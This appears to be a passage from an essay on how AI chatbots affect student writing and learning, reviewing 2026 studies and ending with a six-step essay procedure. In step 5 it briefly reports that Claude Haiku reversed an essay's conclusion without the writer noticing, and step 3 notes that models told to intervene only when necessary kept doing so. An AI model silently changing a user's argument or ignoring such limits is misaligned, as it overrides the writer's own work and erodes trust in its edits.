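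University writing centers have long experience of helping students without taking over. Many American centers began around the 1940s by cleaning up students' papers. From the 1980s on, they turned to helping students become better writers, and many tutors now avoid correcting a text directly. For *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), Liu, Gallagher and colleagues interviewed ten tutors and built a program, Writor, on the same principles. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and rated its approach as good as or better than that of ordinary chatbots, though less deep than a human tutor's. Teachers who were skeptical of AI supported it most strongly. But the reviewers were judging the teaching method, not the progress of students who had used it.

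*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom test with a better design. Students wrote an argument for about half an hour, then revised it for up to an hour with one of two randomly assigned chatbots. One diagnosed weaknesses in the argument and asked questions about them, and the other was a general tutor. The researchers had instructed both not to supply answers or text. However, the session ended with a questionnaire rather than a new essay written alone.

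Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested whether questions help people remember what they write. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that the researchers had made harder to use in different ways. They then had an interview and did 50 arithmetic problems before trying to recall what they had written.

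People were tested on their memory of paragraphs they had written, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.38 for the paragraph they wrote with an ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for the one they wrote with a chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 for the one they wrote alone. The chatbot that only asked questions therefore avoided most of the memory loss seen with the ordinary one. But the test covered only a single session, and people who remember a paragraph aren't necessarily better at writing the next one.

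Another of the six chatbots had people write a tentative answer before it replied. This is similar to the advice to write first, but it didn't clearly improve their memory. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the chatbot's finished prose without reading it closely.

Better feedback can also improve a text without any sign that the writer has learned more. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 354 students in an economics course. Teaching assistants commented on the students' essays with or without AI suggestions, which the assistants could accept, edit or ignore. Students revised their essays better when the assistants had AI suggestions (d = 0.50), but did no better on a test of what they had learned.

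### What schools can do

The simplest of the older ways to make sure that students do their own thinking is to have them write in class, supervised and without AI. This shows teachers what students can do unaided and gives the students practice. A weekly essay in class would be the closest equivalent to the sums that children in the calculator studies still learned to do by hand. But a student with forty minutes and no internet can't do everything that writing calls for, such as checking a claim against a survey.

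Teachers can also ask students to share a draft's version history. Many word processors keep earlier versions of a document, so a teacher can see whether an essay grew over three evenings or was pasted in all at once. This makes it harder to submit ChatGPT's essay untouched, but a determined student can retype it, and the history can't show where her ideas came from.

Some teachers have students keep a record of their decisions about AI. In Australia, some instructors ask for 50 to 75 words on why the student used or rejected each piece of AI output. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the idea in a data science course. Students drafted a short proposal and got eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately bad, such as one recommending a misapplied theory with invented references. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who only had to accept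 or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones. Those who also had to explain each decision accepted 41%. Both groups accepted good suggestions at about the same rate.

That is a large improvement from a simple rule, but students still accepted two in five of the bad suggestions. Tao and colleagues also found that many of the explanations were superficial, and that some students didn't know enough about the subject to spot the errors. The researchers measured what students did with the suggestions, not how they wrote afterwards. They mention a writing program by Alshehri and colleagues that used such records. Students' fluency improved, but the program included so much other teaching that the records may not have been the reason.

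An oral defense, in which a student answers questions about her essay, comes closest to what Socrates wanted. Kosmyna's experiment offers some indirect support for it, because most ChatGPT users could quote their essays once they expected to be asked. Students who know a teacher will question them may likewise pay more attention to what they hand in, though explaining an argument is much harder than memorizing a sentence. Oral defenses also take five hours for a class of 30, at ten minutes per student.

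### Why people may not want this help

Weaker students may give up if AI won't tell them the answer. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged these students and made them rely on the system more. In their own experiment, people who were less confident about fractions asked for full answers more often. A fourteen-year-old who has never seen a good argumentative essay may not know how to respond to a question about her counterargument. The evidence on model answers suggests first showing her a good essay on a different topic, so she can see what an argument looks like but still has to make her own.

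People can also get around the restrictions. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words, so one participant typed long strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier replies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that guide students with questions, much like the hint-giving tutor in Bastani's trial, but a student working at home can switch the mode off or open another program.

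Even people who keep using these chatbots may dislike them. All six of Chen and Gero's versions felt like more work than the ordinary chatbot and took longer than writing alone. The questions annoyed one participant who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts. Several people said they wanted to be able to turn the questions on and off. Chen's note-takers likewise preferred the version that did the most work for them.

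If a chatbot that only asks questions takes longer than writing alone and leaves people remembering slightly less, a student might reasonably wonder why she should use it. The best reason comes from Zhi's experiment, where people who used a chatbot late wrote more balanced essays than people without one. Writers find it hard to think of objections to their own opinions, and the chatbot helped with that.

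### A procedure for a two-page argument

The student whose town may close its main street to cars could combine these findings over two evenings. Nobody has tested the whole procedure below, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

1. She reads two or three sources before she asks AI about the topic, such as the council's traffic count and a letter from the shopkeepers. People who learned from AI summaries wrote shallower advice in Melumad and Yun's experiments, and the early chatbot users in Zhi's remembered less of their documents. If a passage confuses her, she can ask AI to explain it. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor still had an advantage a week later.

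2. She writes one sentence saying which side she is on and why, then drafts quickly without AI. The Dutch students who reported the largest gains in understanding had worked this way, though they were rating themselves. Zhi's results support drafting alone first only for people with enough time. If the essay is due in ten minutes, she will probably write a better one by starting with AI, but she shouldn't expect to learn much from it.

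3. She shows AI the draft and asks for three questions from a shopkeeper who disagrees with her. This has the best support of any step that uses AI, since late access made essays more balanced and questions preserved people's memory of what they wrote. She should tell the program not to answer the questions or rewrite anything, and she may have to repeat it. When Teo and colleagues told models to step in only if it was truly necessary, they still behaved much as before.

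4. She answers the questions in her own words and changes the essay to match. If one of them is about deliveries, she might find out that most vans come before ten in the morning, and argue for closing the street after that. Her thesis is now different, so she has to rewrite her opening. The support for this step comes mainly from theories of how writers discover ideas. Bi and colleagues' program enforces something similar, but they haven't tested whether it works. She shouldn't ask AI for a better version of her answers, because that is roughly what happened with the chatbot that had people write first and then supplied the prose.

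5. She leaves grammar until last, and asks for a list of mistakes instead of a corrected essay. For each one, she decides whether to accept the change and notes why. Explaining their decisions helped Tao's students reject bad advice, although their suggestions were mostly about content. A list also makes it harder for a model to reverse her conclusion unnoticed, as Claude Haiku did with the essay on self-driving cars.

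6. A few days later, she explains her argument to a friend without looking at it. Recalling a text from memory is one of the better-tested ways to learn it. She then spends twenty minutes writing about a new question, such as whether the town should charge for parking, with no AI at all. This is the only step that tells her anything about her unaided writing. If she can't get past the first paragraph, she should keep AI out of her next essay for longer.
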